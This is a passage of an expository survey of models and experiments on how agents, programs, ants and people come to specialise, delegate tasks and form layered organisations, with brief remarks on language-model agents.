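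The producer's head start strongly affects the balance. If *a* is the number of seeds the finder eats before the others arrive, *F* the size of the patch and *G* the size of the group, both roles get the same amount of food when producers make up *a*/*F* + 1/*G* of the group. If a finder could eat 10 seeds first, six birds would search instead of three. An agent that gets credit for its script, or can use it for a day before the others see it, has a similar head start.

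### Programs that exchanged hints

In these models, agents share finished discoveries. Sharing partial results could help a group more, since one agent may have the piece another lacks. In 1991, Clearwater, Huberman and Hogg tested this with programs that solved constraint puzzles and exchanged hints. Their study suggested a superlinear speed-up, meaning doubling the number of programs would cut the solution time by more than half.

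In *Reputation blackboard systems*, Fontanari (2017) repeated the exercise with the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Each letter stands for a different digit, and only one of the 3,628,800 possible assignments makes the sum correct. The programs wrote hints on a shared blackboard. A hint was a set of digits that made one column add up. Of the 351 possible hints, six belonged to the solution. At each step, one program picked a hint at random from the board, changed its own assignment to fit, and posted any new hints that resulted.

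Writing hints on the board made the search about ten times faster than blind guessing. With the board, a hundred programs finished about a hundred times sooner than one, so the total number of steps was about the same. A hundred programs guessing separately would also have finished about a hundred times sooner than a single guesser, so Fontanari found no superlinear gain from adding programs.

This is because the board fills up early. A single program posts all 351 hints within roughly 13,000 steps, while solving the puzzle takes about 360,000 on average. After that, there are no new hints to post, and the programs search independently using the same list.

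Fontanari then gave every hint a reputation score, based on how close the posting program's full assignment came to a correct sum. Programs picked hints with better scores more often. The table gives approximate numbers of steps, calculated from his results.

| | Total steps, one program | Total steps, 100 programs | Steps per program, 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guessing | 3,600,000 | 3,600,000 | 36,000 |
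| Hints without reputation | 360,000 | 360,000 | 3,600 |
| Hints with reputation | 15,000 | 190,000 | 1,900 |

With reputations, a single program was about 200 times as efficient as a blind guesser. It used the board as a memory of its own successes and failures. A hundred programs finished about eight times as fast as one, but did nearly thirteen times as much work in total. Fontanari suggests that some programs got stuck on a wrong assignment that happened to score well, and misled the others. In very large groups, programs also repeated one another's searches.

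The two studies differ in ways that could explain some of the disagreement. Fontanari measured the time until the first program succeeded, while the earlier work measured how long each program took. He also used a longer list of hints, and his programs were identical, so they could not benefit from complementary skills. Even so, his comparison is a useful check on any claim that sharing helped a team. A fair test gives a single agent the same notes and the same total computing as the team. If the single agent does as well, the benefit came from the notes.

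### A hundred agents and two sites

Unlike copied discoveries, some resources, such as the machine's memory, are rival, meaning that one agent's use leaves less for the others. A shared file is easy to copy but can also be rival, because two agents that edit it at the same time may erase each other's changes, as coding agents have done.

In *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies*, Huberman and Hogg (1988) studied rival resources in computer networks of the kind Huberman called open systems. Huberman explained the idea to general readers in *The Ecology of Computation*. A single computer has a central scheduler with information about the whole system. In an open network, each running program chooses which machine or printer to use, and its information may be incomplete and late. He compared such programs to the members of a biological community.

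Suppose that 100 agents each choose between two sites. The first gives each of its users a payoff of 100 − *n*, where *n* is the number of users there, and the second gives 80 − *m*, where *m* is the number at the second. If one site gives a higher payoff, agents move to it and its payoff falls. They stop moving when 100 − *n* = 80 − *m*. Since *n* and *m* add up to 100, this puts 60 agents at the first site and 40 at the second, each receiving 40. An agent that moved alone would receive 39, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium.

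No agent assigned the sites or needed to know what the whole group was doing. The result is also nearly the best possible. The highest total comes from a split of 55 and 45, which yields an average of 40.5.

Choosing at random would lower the average payoff only slightly. If every agent independently picked the first site with a probability of 60 per cent, the number of agents at each site would vary by about five either way, and the average payoff would be 39.5. So agents need not choose sites precisely, as long as their errors are independent.

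### What old information does

When many agents react to the same out-of-date report, they can all do badly even though each chooses sensibly given what it knows. Suppose the report shows 50 agents at each site, so that the first site yields 50 per agent and the second 30. All the agents choose the first site, where each now earns nothing. The next report shows the second site empty and apparently yielding 80, so they all move there and each loses 20. As long as they keep switching, they earn an average of −10, compared with 40 in equilibrium.

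This is an extreme case, because agents rarely all reconsider at once. The model has a more gradual version, which Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out as an equation:

d*f*/d*t* = −*α*(*f* − *ρ*).

Here *f* is the fraction of agents at the first site, *α* is the rate at which each agent reconsiders, and *ρ* is the chance that an agent reconsidering now prefers the first site, which depends on the payoffs a time *τ* earlier. Agents also misjudge each payoff by a random error with standard deviation *σ*. When *σ* is small, nearly all agents who reconsider pick the site that looks better, but their choices divide more evenly as *σ* grows.

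The number of agents at each site settles if reports arrive without delay. A delay can make the numbers oscillate, and for some payoffs the oscillations become chaotic, meaning that they never repeat and tiny differences soon lead to a different course. The delay a group can tolerate depends on how often its agents reconsider. An hour-old report is harmless if agents change sites once a week, but could be disastrous if they change every minute.

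For the two sites above, the equation gives the age of information beyond which swings persist. If agents typically misjudge payoffs by 10, this threshold is about a third of the average time between one agent's decisions. It rises to about three-quarters of that interval with an error of 20, and to nearly two and a half times the interval with an error of 40. With an error of 60, the swings die out however old the information is.

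Accurate judgement can therefore make a group less stable, because it makes agents respond alike. Two models of other situations have the same property. In *Beliefs and Cooperation*, agents decide whether to contribute to a group. Long delays cause oscillations when uncertainty is low, and adding uncertainty or diversity removes them. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an institution responds late to what agents do. When its response is sharper, a shorter delay is enough to turn steady behaviour into cycles.

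Youssefmir and Huberman note that random error pulls the numbers of agents at the two sites towards equality, however good each site is. This does no harm in the example, where a 50–50 split gives the same total as 60–40, but it would reduce the total substantially if one site were far better. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, proposed deliberately introducing error by selectively giving agents false information about how busy the resources are.

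Agents could instead report more often, but *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) points out that communication can reduce the age of information only to some minimum, and that agents have to spend effort processing what they receive. Giving all the agents the same goal does not remove the difficulty either. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* shows that free-riding problems can arise from limited information alone, even in systems whose designers had a single overall goal.

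### Rewarding the strategies that work

Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, found a way to stop the swings without a scheduler. Agents can follow different strategies for using information, and the share of agents following each strategy grows if it is effective and shrinks if it is not. Variety develops without being rewarded directly, because other strategies become more effective when most agents follow the same one.

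Suppose most agents act on reports five minutes old, and the crowd swings between the two sites about every ten minutes. An agent that acts on older reports will often arrive at a site as the others leave. It earns more, so other agents adopt its strategy. As they do, the group splits into agents heading in opposite directions, and the swings shrink.

Youssefmir and Huberman illustrate this with a hundred strategies that use information of different ages. At first, 99 per cent of agents use the most recent information, and the number at each site fluctuates chaotically. Once agents can switch strategies, the numbers settle. Hogg and Huberman calculated the minimum diversity needed for this, so a population with too few strategies may never settle.

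In a finite group, this stability does not last. In simulations with 5,000 agents, Youssefmir and Huberman saw sudden bursts of instability between long stable periods. When the number of agents at each site is steady, old and new reports are the same, so no strategy has an advantage and the mix of strategies drifts at random until it can no longer keep the system stable. The swings then return, giving the rarer strategies an advantage again, and the group recovers. When agents switched strategies more often, the group recovered faster but also became unstable more often.

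The group therefore loses diversity when diversity seems unnecessary. Copies of one program are especially vulnerable because they start with no diversity. If B and C apply the same rule to the same report that the machine is free, both will start a large job.

### The El Farol problem

In 1994, the economist Brian Arthur described a related problem named after a bar in Santa Fe. Every week, a hundred people each decide whether to go to the bar, without consulting one another and knowing only how many came in earlier weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up and unpleasant otherwise.

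A forecast cannot be correct if everyone shares it and acts on it. If everyone expects a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded, and if everyone expects a crowd, they all stay away and it is empty. Delay causes the problem at the two sites, but not here, because last week's attendance figure is accurate.

Arthur gave each simulated person several rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance soon averaged about 60, although it varied from week to week and people kept changing rules. As in Hogg and Huberman's model, agents choose strategies that have worked recently, and a strategy stops working when too many agents adopt it.

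An average attendance of 60 is a poor measure of how well people do. If each person went with a probability of 60 per cent, the average would also be 60, but the bar would be too crowded on about half the nights. A fixed list of 59 regulars would be better than staying at home for those on it and no worse for those left out. It would also be a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who joined would make the evening unpleasant for everyone, including themselves. But people who are only trying to predict the crowd have no particular reason to arrive at this list, and those left off might prefer to take turns.

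### Niches and wasted effort

Crowding sorts agents usefully when they have somewhere else to go and their leaving benefits those who stay, as with the two sites. If the second site instead paid 40 however many agents used it, 60 agents would still choose the first site, because with 60 users it pays 40 too. All 100 would then earn 40, the same as if the first site did not exist. With only 30 users, the first site would pay 70 and the average would be 49, but each of the other agents would then have reason to move to the first site. This is Rogers's result again, with exploring as the fixed alternative and copying as the crowded site.

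Competition for a single prize has no such outlet. Suppose the machine is worth 12 to whichever agent gets it, and each agent that spends 3 preparing a job has an equal chance of getting it. With two agents competing, each expects to gain 6 − 3 = 3. A third would still expect to gain 4 − 3 = 1, so it has reason to join. With a fourth, each agent would just break even, and the group would spend 12 to obtain something worth 12. A queue or a draw would allocate the machine with almost none of this spending.

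Youssefmir and Huberman also allow for payoffs that rise as more agents use a resource, as might happen with a message board that is useful only if others read it. Agents then have reason to gather at one resource, and spreading out would be wasteful.

Crowding can spread agents over several sites without giving them lasting niches. With 60 agents at one site and 40 at the other, payoffs are the same whether the same agents stay at each site for months or change places every hour. If moving reduces an agent's payoff by 5 and agents consider only their next payoff, nobody moves as long as the first site has between 57 and 63 users. Whoever happened to arrive there first will remain, and an observer would see a lasting division between two kinds of agent that started out identical.

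Moving costs also reduce the damage from old reports, because agents no longer move in response to small differences in the reported payoffs. Preferences can have a similar effect. In another of Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations, all the agents had equally old information but could adopt different preferences for one site or the other. The number of agents at each site again settled, apart from occasional bursts. If agents also get better at using the site where they stay, specialising gives them a further reason not to leave. But when the sites change in value, agents that ignore small differences will be slow to notice that their site has become a poor one.

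## Models of delegation and layers

Agents can copy or crowd one another without making a request, but delegation requires one agent to decide to hand a task to another. A layered organisation consists largely of such decisions, and each agent can make them by considering only its own goal.

### One agent's choice

An agent gains by delegating a task when

*V* > *B* + *K* + *pL*.

Here *V* is the value of the time that delegating frees, *B* is the cost of briefing the other agent, *K* is the cost of checking the result, *p* is the chance that the other agent fails, and *L* is the loss if it does. Any fee also goes on the right-hand side.

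Say D needs 60 minutes to clean a batch of files. Briefing B takes D 10 minutes and checking the work takes 15. One time in five, D has to discard B's work and spend the 60 minutes after all, which adds 12 minutes on average. Delegating therefore takes D 37 minutes on average and saves 23. If D could clean the batch in 15 minutes, briefing would still take 10, checking might take 4, and the risk of failure would add 3. That makes 17 minutes, so D should do the work itself. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "complexity floor" for the limit below which negotiating, specifying and verifying a task takes more effort than the task is worth.

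They list eleven characteristics of tasks, most of which affect a particular term of the inequality.

| Term | Larger when the task | Smaller when the task |
|---|---|---|
| Value of freed time, *V* | is long or complex | is short and simple |
| Briefing, *B* | depends on much background | is self-contained |
| Checking, *K* | has results that are hard to verify or a matter of taste | has results that a program can test |
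| Chance of failure, *p* | is ambiguous or unpredictable | is clear and routine |
| Loss from failure, *L* | is critical or irreversible | is minor or easy to undo |

Tasks that would free more time if delegated are often harder to specify and verify. Open-ended research, for example, takes a lot of time but is hard to specify and check. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting such a task until somebody can verify each piece. Each split adds another briefing and another result to combine, so splitting helps only while it reduces the work of checking and the losses from failure by more than the work it adds.

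If B has cleaned many batches well, D can trust it enough to inspect a few files instead of all of them. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, so B's record on simple files may reveal little about how it would handle difficult ones.

The value of freed time depends on what the delegating agent would do with it. Even if D cleans files faster than B, D may gain from delegating if it has something better to do. But if the two agents are identical and equally busy, B's hour is worth as much as D's, and handing over the batch only adds briefing and checking to the total work. The group can still gain if the agents work in parallel to meet a deadline, or if B already has useful notes. Otherwise D gains and B loses, so B has reason to refuse. A language-model agent may comply anyway, since Tomašev and colleagues point out that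 a trained tendency to please and follow instructions can make it reluctant to reject a request.

B may also hand part of the job to C, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board in July 2026. D then relies on C's work but may be unable to inspect it. If each hand-over has a 90 per cent chance of preserving what the first agent wanted, a chain of three hand-overs has a 73 per cent chance. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should check C's work and send D a signed report. D would then need to judge only how well B checks C's work.

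### Workers who ask and helpers who answer

An agent that meets a problem it cannot solve can learn the answer or ask somebody who knows it. Luis Garicano built a model of organisation on this choice in 2000, and *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) extended it to a whole economy.

In the model, each worker meets one problem per period and produces one unit of output by solving it. Some problems are common and others rare. Learning takes effort, so workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a helper, who produces nothing directly. The helper spends a fraction *h* of a period on each question, whether or not the helper knows the answer.

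If workers solve a share *F* of their problems, *n* workers ask *n*(1 − *F*) questions, which take the helper *nh*(1 − *F*) of a period. The helper is fully occupied when this equals 1, so one helper can serve

*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *F*)) workers.

With *F* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.25, the helper's span of control, the number of agents whom one agent can direct or assist, is 1/(0.25 × 0.2) = 20. This calculation uses only averages. If questions arrive at random, a fully occupied helper's queue will keep growing, so the practical span is smaller.

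If the helper can solve 95 per cent of all problems, the twenty workers produce 19 units with its help. If all 21 agents worked alone, the workers would produce 16 units and the helper 0.95, or 16.95 in total. Its help therefore adds about two units, before counting the effort of learning the rarer problems. This gain disappears if each question takes more than about 0.79 of a period. If a question takes a whole period or more, no helper is worthwhile in this model, however much it knows.

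The first helpers won't be able to answer some questions, but they can pass them to others who can solve even rarer problems. In a group of 400 workers, the layers might look like this.

| Layer | Agents | Questions received per period | Problems solved by this layer or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 400 | none | 80% |
| First helpers | 20 | 80 | 95% |
| Second helpers | 5 | 20 | 99% |
| Top helper | 1 | 4 | up to 100% |

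Each layer is smaller than the one below because fewer problems reach it. The top helper is worth having if it solves more than one of the four problems passed to it, since working alone it could solve at most one per period.

Questions move up in steps because workers do not know who has the answer. Sending questions to the less expert helpers first keeps the easy ones from reaching the experts. If workers could label their unsolved problems accurately, they would take each one straight to the right specialist, and the layers would disappear. When agents share a folder, a good index of which agent has solved problems with which type of file could therefore remove the need for a layer of helpers.

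### Cheaper messages and cheaper knowledge

If the time per question falls from 0.25 to 0.125, the helper's span doubles from 20 to 40. The span also doubles if the time per question stays at 0.25 but workers learn to solve 90 per cent of their problems. Counting only the workers per helper would not distinguish these changes, although they affect the workers differently.

When questions take less time, workers have less reason to learn, because they can easily ask for help. If the share of problems they solve fell from 80 to 70 per cent, the span would rise only to about 27. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg find that as questions take less time, helpers solve more of the problems, and teams grow and gain layers. In one set of calculations, every agent worked alone when a question took 0.98 of a period. At 0.8, the most able agent had about 6 production workers below it, and at 0.7 it had about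 110, with a layer of managers in between. Over the same range, the share of problems that the most able worker could solve fell from 95 to 78 per cent.

When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, for example through better ways to search stored information, agents at every level learn more. Workers then solve more problems themselves, and more agents can work without an organisation. Where communication is difficult, the number of layers also falls. Easier access to knowledge widens income differences throughout the economy, whereas easier communication narrows them among workers and widens them among the agents at the top.

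Programs may not fit the assumption that each agent has to acquire its knowledge separately. Four copies of one program start with the same knowledge, so none can serve as a helper for the others until it has acquired notes, tools or access that they lack. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, describe a case where such differences are useful. An agent that uses many software tools has to understand and compare all of them. If a separate agent manages each provider's tools, the first agent only has to explain what it needs. Xian and colleagues add that the extra agents create more ways for coordination to fail, and that language-model agents do not always keep to their assigned roles over a long exchange. Such inconsistency would make it hard to build a layer on specialised helpers.

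### Layers without an owner

Knowing how many helpers would be efficient does not explain why anyone becomes one. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg therefore let each agent choose its occupation and how much to learn, instead of having a planner assign jobs. Each agent tries to earn as much as it can, and some learn more easily than others.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers and ignoring learning costs, that workers keep their output and pay a helper a fee for each question. A worker that solves 80 per cent of its problems alone solves 95 per cent with help and asks 0.2 questions per period, so it gains if the fee is below 0.75. The helper answers four questions per period and would earn 0.95 alone, so it gains if the fee is above about 0.24. At a fee of 0.5, each worker earns 0.85 instead of 0.8 and the helper earns 2, so two layers can form with each agent choosing its role for its own benefit.

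In the full model, agents who find learning hardest become workers, more able agents become helpers, and the most able take the top positions. Some agents may work alone. Better helpers work with better workers, who solve the easy problems themselves and pass on only the hard ones. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg prove that the model has one equilibrium and that it is efficient, meaning no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off.

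They also show that three familiar institutions lead to the same layers. A firm can pay wages to workers and managers, workers can hire consultants, or agents can sell problems they cannot solve, as lawyers do when they refer a client for a fee. So the model predicts who will help whom but not who will employ whom, and no one in the chain of questions and answers needs the authority to give orders.

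Layers can also form among agents of equal ability, as Garicano had shown. If learning the rarer problems cost each agent 0.3 per period, for example, agents would keep becoming helpers until the fee fell to about 0.3. Workers and helpers would then both earn about 0.89 after learning costs, more than the 0.8 they would earn working without help. The layers would remain even though all agents were equally well off, but this calculation does not determine which agents become helpers.

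The efficiency result depends on every exchange having a price. If agents in the shared folder cannot pay one another, a helper gives up its own file-cleaning and receives nothing, so all four may prefer asking questions to answering them. Joint scoring or repeated favours could replace payment, both here and for the upkeep of A's script.

Some evidence suggests that such layers make people more productive. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, found that the earnings and organisation of American lawyers generally fitted the model's main predictions. By fitting the model to the data, they estimated that hierarchical work raised the lawyers' production by at least 30 per cent. This estimate therefore depends on the model being roughly right.

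### Simon's watchmakers

Layers can also arise in the work itself. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. An interruption destroys only the subassembly he is working on.

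Simon assumed a 1 per cent chance of interruption each time a part was added and estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to assemble a watch. The ratio is closer to 2,000, because Simon's approximation used only about five steps for each of Hora's subassemblies instead of ten. The ratio depends heavily on the chance of interruption.

| Chance of interruption at each step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
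|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1% | 2,300,000 | 1,170 |

Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, so he is slower than Tempus when neither is interrupted. In return for the extra work, he loses less when he is interrupted. When Simon applied the parable to biology, he warned against taking his figure seriously, although he thought the parable's assumptions understated the advantage of stable parts.

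Simon gave a related example from problem solving. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can confirm one part of the solution before moving on and needs only about 500 attempts. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting tasks until each piece can be verified, which has a similar advantage because a failure in one piece need not spoil the rest.

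Simon argued that complex systems in nature often have parts within parts because systems with stable intermediate forms have had time to evolve. This argument does not show that anyone needs to be in command. Simon used "hierarchy" for any system made of subsystems within subsystems, including those with no relation of subordination, so by his definition diamonds and books are hierarchies. The complex forms may arise by purely random processes, with the stable ones surviving. Hora, the watchmaker in Simon's parable, works alone, but a team could copy his method by saving finished pieces in a shared folder, without any member directing the others.

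### Groups that are nearly independent

Simon's account of how a system's parts interact is more relevant to coordinators. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with those inside them, but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their overall state.

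His example was a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach almost the same temperature within hours, while differences between rooms last for days. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

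A coordinator of nearly independent teams can similarly work from a short summary of each team, which lets it oversee more agents. If one team cleans dates and another cleans addresses, the coordinator may need to know only how many files each has left. But if both teams depend on the same machine's memory, one large job can stop them both, and progress reports that omit memory use won't show the problem. So the effort needed to coordinate a group depends partly on how the work is divided, and a bad division can make the job impossible even for a very capable coordinator.

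### Unequal groups through imitation

In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model, agents who earn more do so because they learn more easily. *Division of Labor, Economic Specialization, and the Evolution of Social Stratification* (Henrich and Boyd, 2008) showed that lasting inequality between groups can also arise without differences in ability and without force or deception.

The model divides a population into two groups. Each person has either a high role, such as management or metalworking, or a low role, such as farming or herding. People meet in pairs to exchange. Two people in the same role receive only a basic payoff. Two people in different roles also create a surplus *G*, of which the person in the high role receives a share *γ* of at least half. People tend to copy whoever does well, but mostly within their own group.

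Suppose the surplus is 50, the high role receives 70 per cent of it, and everyone exchanges with the other group. In the egalitarian equilibrium, 70 per cent of each group takes the high role. Both roles then earn an average of 10.5 above the basic payoff, so neither role spreads. But 58 per cent of meetings are between two people in the same role and produce no surplus.

If one group takes only the high role and the other only the low role, every meeting produces the full surplus. Members of the high group earn 35 above the basic payoff, and members of the low group earn 15, which is still more than they would earn under equality. A low-group member who switched to the high role would meet only people in the high role and earn no surplus. People in the low group who copy their most successful neighbours will therefore keep the low role.

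Stratification breaks down if people or ideas move between groups too often. With exchange always between groups, it is stable when

*Gβγ*(1 − *γ*) > 2*m*,

where *β* measures how strongly people respond to differences in payoff when they copy, and *m* is the chance of moving to the other group in each step. With *β* = 0.01, the example gives 0.105 > 2*m*, so stratification persists while fewer than about 5 per cent of people move per step. Exchange within groups also weakens it. If a quarter of exchanges take place within groups, the limit falls to about 2.6 per cent. If partners meet at random, Henrich and Boyd's condition cannot hold.

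A larger surplus makes stratification more likely, and so does a more equal split, because *γ*(1 − *γ*) is largest when each role receives half. If the high role took 90 per cent, the limit on movement would fall from about 5 to about 2 per cent. An upper group that takes a larger share can therefore undermine the stratification it benefits from. Henrich and Boyd also suggest that stratified societies may outcompete egalitarian ones because they produce more in total.

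The model assumes that the two groups already exist and that the roles complement each other. Henrich and Boyd present it as one of several routes to stratification. It contains no delegation, since neither group directs the other, even if the high role is called management. For two teams of programs that copy mostly from their own folders, the model would predict lasting differences in role and reward only if the teams also depended on exchanging work.

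### Adding value or only being central

An agent in the middle of a group may be there because it improves the others' work or only because their messages pass through it. Counting messages cannot distinguish these cases. The helper with twenty workers receives four questions per period whether or not it knows more than they do. If it can solve 95 per cent of all problems, the group of 21 produces 19 units. If it can solve only the 80 per cent that the workers already solve, the group produces 16, less than the 16.8 that 21 agents would produce alone. The helper raises the group's output above that level only if it can solve more than about 84 per cent of all problems.

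A central agent can earn a good income without adding to output. If workers can reach the helper only through D, D can charge for passing on each question. The helper needs at least 0.24 per question and the workers will pay up to 0.75, so D could take as much as 0.51. Giving the workers direct access to the helper would end D's income without reducing output.

A leader can be useful without having any special ability. Specialists who would otherwise choose their tasks by coin toss only need to know who does what, which they could learn from any agent or from a list in the folder. An arbitrary choice of leader may then work well, as when language-model agents in one experiment chose theirs by its position in a list.

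If output falls when the central agent is removed, that is weak evidence of the agent's value, because the others may just be waiting for its messages. The test should give them time and permission to contact one another directly. If output then recovers, they did not need a coordinator. If it stays low, an experimenter can put another member in the central position. A recovery at that point would mean that the group needed a coordinator but not that particular agent, while a continued shortfall would suggest that the original coordinator had knowledge or abilities the replacement lacked.

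## Experiments with insects and people

The models describe how specialists, helpers and copiers could arise, but they do not establish whether real groups produce them. Experimenters can find out by bringing a group together without assigning roles, changing one condition, such as group size, and recording what each member does.

### Ants with the same genes and age

Workers in an ordinary ant colony differ in age, genes and body shape, so it is hard to know whether their roles come from these differences or from living together. The clonal raider ant largely avoids this problem. It has no queens, its workers reproduce asexually, and each worker can do every task, including laying eggs. In *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour at the onset of group living* (2018), Ulrich, Saragosti and colleagues compared colonies of 1 to 16 workers that all had the same genotype and age. They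 painted coloured dots on the ants so that software could track each one on camera. According to Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social*, they observed the ants for 45 days.

The study measured division of labour by how much the ants in a colony differed in what they did and how consistently each ant behaved. As colony size increased, the ants became more varied and more specialised. Division of labour appeared in colonies of only six ants.

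Larger colonies also grew faster for their size. Ulrich (2019), in *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants*, reports that ants in larger colonies lived longer and had more offspring, which developed faster. The ants rarely left the larvae unattended.

The change in colony size could have caused both the specialisation and the colonies' success, so this doesn't mean that one led to the other. Larger colonies also kept conditions in the nest steadier, and in the model by Ulrich and colleagues this came mainly from the number of ants and less from the division of labour. Numbers alone can help even when no ant specialises. If each ant independently spends half its time with the larvae, one ant leaves them unattended half the time, while six ants leave them unattended less than 2 per cent of the time.

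In *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants*, the team reports that it expected to need a model in which ants influence one another socially, and ran the standard response-threshold model only as a baseline. The baseline, which assumes small initial differences between ants, reproduced the results without any social interaction. This shows that thresholds could produce the pattern, but other mechanisms might produce it too.

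*Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* describes a later study of 120 colonies that found a limit to this explanation. The researchers mixed raider ants of different genotypes, ages and body types. Some mixtures increased the ants' existing differences in behaviour, and others reduced them.

### Group size in other animals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, found that nearly identical raider ants also divided the work of defence, and did so more in larger colonies. Taborsky and colleagues cite similar effects of group size in harvester ants and Damaraland mole rats. Mole rat breeders and helpers behave more differently in larger groups, where breeders seem to do less of the exhausting digging.

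Comparisons between species also link larger colonies to greater division of labour, but they are weaker evidence of cause. Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, warn that colony size varies with other things that could also favour specialists. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, examined 546 ant species, ranging from species whose workers can reproduce sexually to species whose workers are sterile and 300 times smaller than the queen. These differences evolved over many generations, whereas the raider ants divided their work within weeks and without genetic change.

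### Discovering exchange

In *Exchange and Specialization as a Discovery Process* (working paper 2006, journal article 2009), Crockett, Smith and Wilson tested whether people would discover without prompting that they could trade. Each participant had a house and a field on a computer screen and divided ten seconds of production time between red and blue goods. Participants then had 90 seconds to drag goods into houses and could write to everyone in a chat room. They earned money for the goods in their own house at the end of the period. The instructions did not mention that they could put goods into somebody else's house.

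Half the participants needed three reds for every blue, and the other half needed two blues for every red. The first type was much better at making red and the second at making blue. Both types had accelerating returns in the good they were better at making. For example, a participant of the second type made about 27 blues by spending half the time on them and 110 by spending all of it.

A self-sufficient participant could earn 30 or 26 cents per period, depending on type. If two participants of different types each made only the good they were better at making, they could trade 40 reds for 30 blues and earn 90 and 80 cents. But a participant who specialised completely and then failed to trade earned nothing.

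Crockett and colleagues ran six groups of each size for 40 periods, which took about 90 minutes. They counted anyone who spent at least 90 per cent of their time on the good they were better at producing as a specialist.

| People in group | Groups that discovered exchange | Specialists at the end | Share of the possible gain from trade achieved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 50% | almost 50% |
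| 4 | 6 of 6 | 77% | about 50% |
| 8 | 6 of 6 | 22% | just over 20% |

Sixteen of the 18 groups discovered exchange, and 12 of them did so in the first two periods. Specialisation took much longer. In the groups of two and four, at most 3 per cent of people specialised in the first six periods.

The main obstacle for the pairs was thinking of exchange at all. Two pairs never tried it, and two others began only in periods 18 and 19. In one of these pairs, a participant wondered whether the other could give them objects, and the two compared which colour each made faster. Both specialised completely in the next period.

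In larger groups, people soon discovered exchange but struggled to find and keep a suitable partner. Nearly everyone in the groups of four and eight traded at least briefly with nearly everyone else. Sometimes two people of the first type settled into trading with each other, which earned them only slightly more than self-sufficiency and left the others without suitable partners. People in groups of eight gave up sooner, and by the end almost 80 per cent of them were roughly self-sufficient. The rest had formed pairs that did not usually admit a third person.

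These results complicate Smith's claim that a larger market encourages specialisation. A group of eight contains more possible partners than a pair, but people have to find the right one and build trust, which is a coordination cost of the kind Becker and Murphy described. Better information about production did not noticeably ease this problem. When Crockett and colleagues gave groups of four a full table of what they could produce, about as many people specialised as without it.

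Growing the groups gradually worked much better. In a further treatment, eight people spent 20 periods in four separate pairs, each with one person of each type. The pairs then merged into groups of four, and ten periods later into one group of eight. Three of the six sessions moved steadily towards the full gain from trade, two improved soon after all eight people came together, and one stayed self-sufficient. By the end, two-thirds of the participants were specialists who earned at least twice what self-sufficiency would have paid. These specialists all still traded only with their original partner. Successful pairs often coached the others, and in one session exchange spread from a single pair to all eight people.

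Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference from the ordinary groups of eight. However, Crockett and colleagues designed this treatment after seeing the earlier results and ran it with students recruited later. The treatment also gave people both a suitable partner and a long time alone with that partner, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

The participants were also students who had bought and sold things all their lives. Crockett and colleagues reply that using markets every day does not teach people how exchange makes specialisation possible, and some pairs never traded, which supports this reply. Still, participants brought ideas about trade to the experiment, much as a language-model agent brings ideas about managers from its training text.

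### Why some people stopped reacting

Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, studied a task in which people shared one goal and could not talk. They divided 106 students into 18 groups of between 2 and 17. A computer secretly chose a target between 51 and 100, and each member entered a number from 0 to 50. Everyone then learned whether the sum of the group's numbers was too high or too low and, in one version of the task, by how much. Members could change their numbers in the next round. A game ended when the sum matched the target or after 15 rounds, and each group played ten games.

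| Group size | Average rounds with exact feedback | Average rounds with "too high" or "too low" |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 4–7 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| 10–17 | 11.1 | 12.0 |

Larger groups were slower because too many people reacted at once. Suppose the numbers chosen by 17 people add up to 5 less than the target. If everyone adds just 1, the sum becomes 12 too high. The group would succeed if one person added 5 and the others did nothing, but the members have no way to agree on who that person should be.

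Many members of large groups solved this by holding back. In interviews afterwards, they said they had stopped changing their numbers near the target because they expected somebody else to react and feared overshooting. Others continued to adjust. In large groups, each person's reactions became more consistent as a game went on. Large groups also reached the target sooner when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted. Small groups did not benefit from such differences, and their members became more alike over the ten games.

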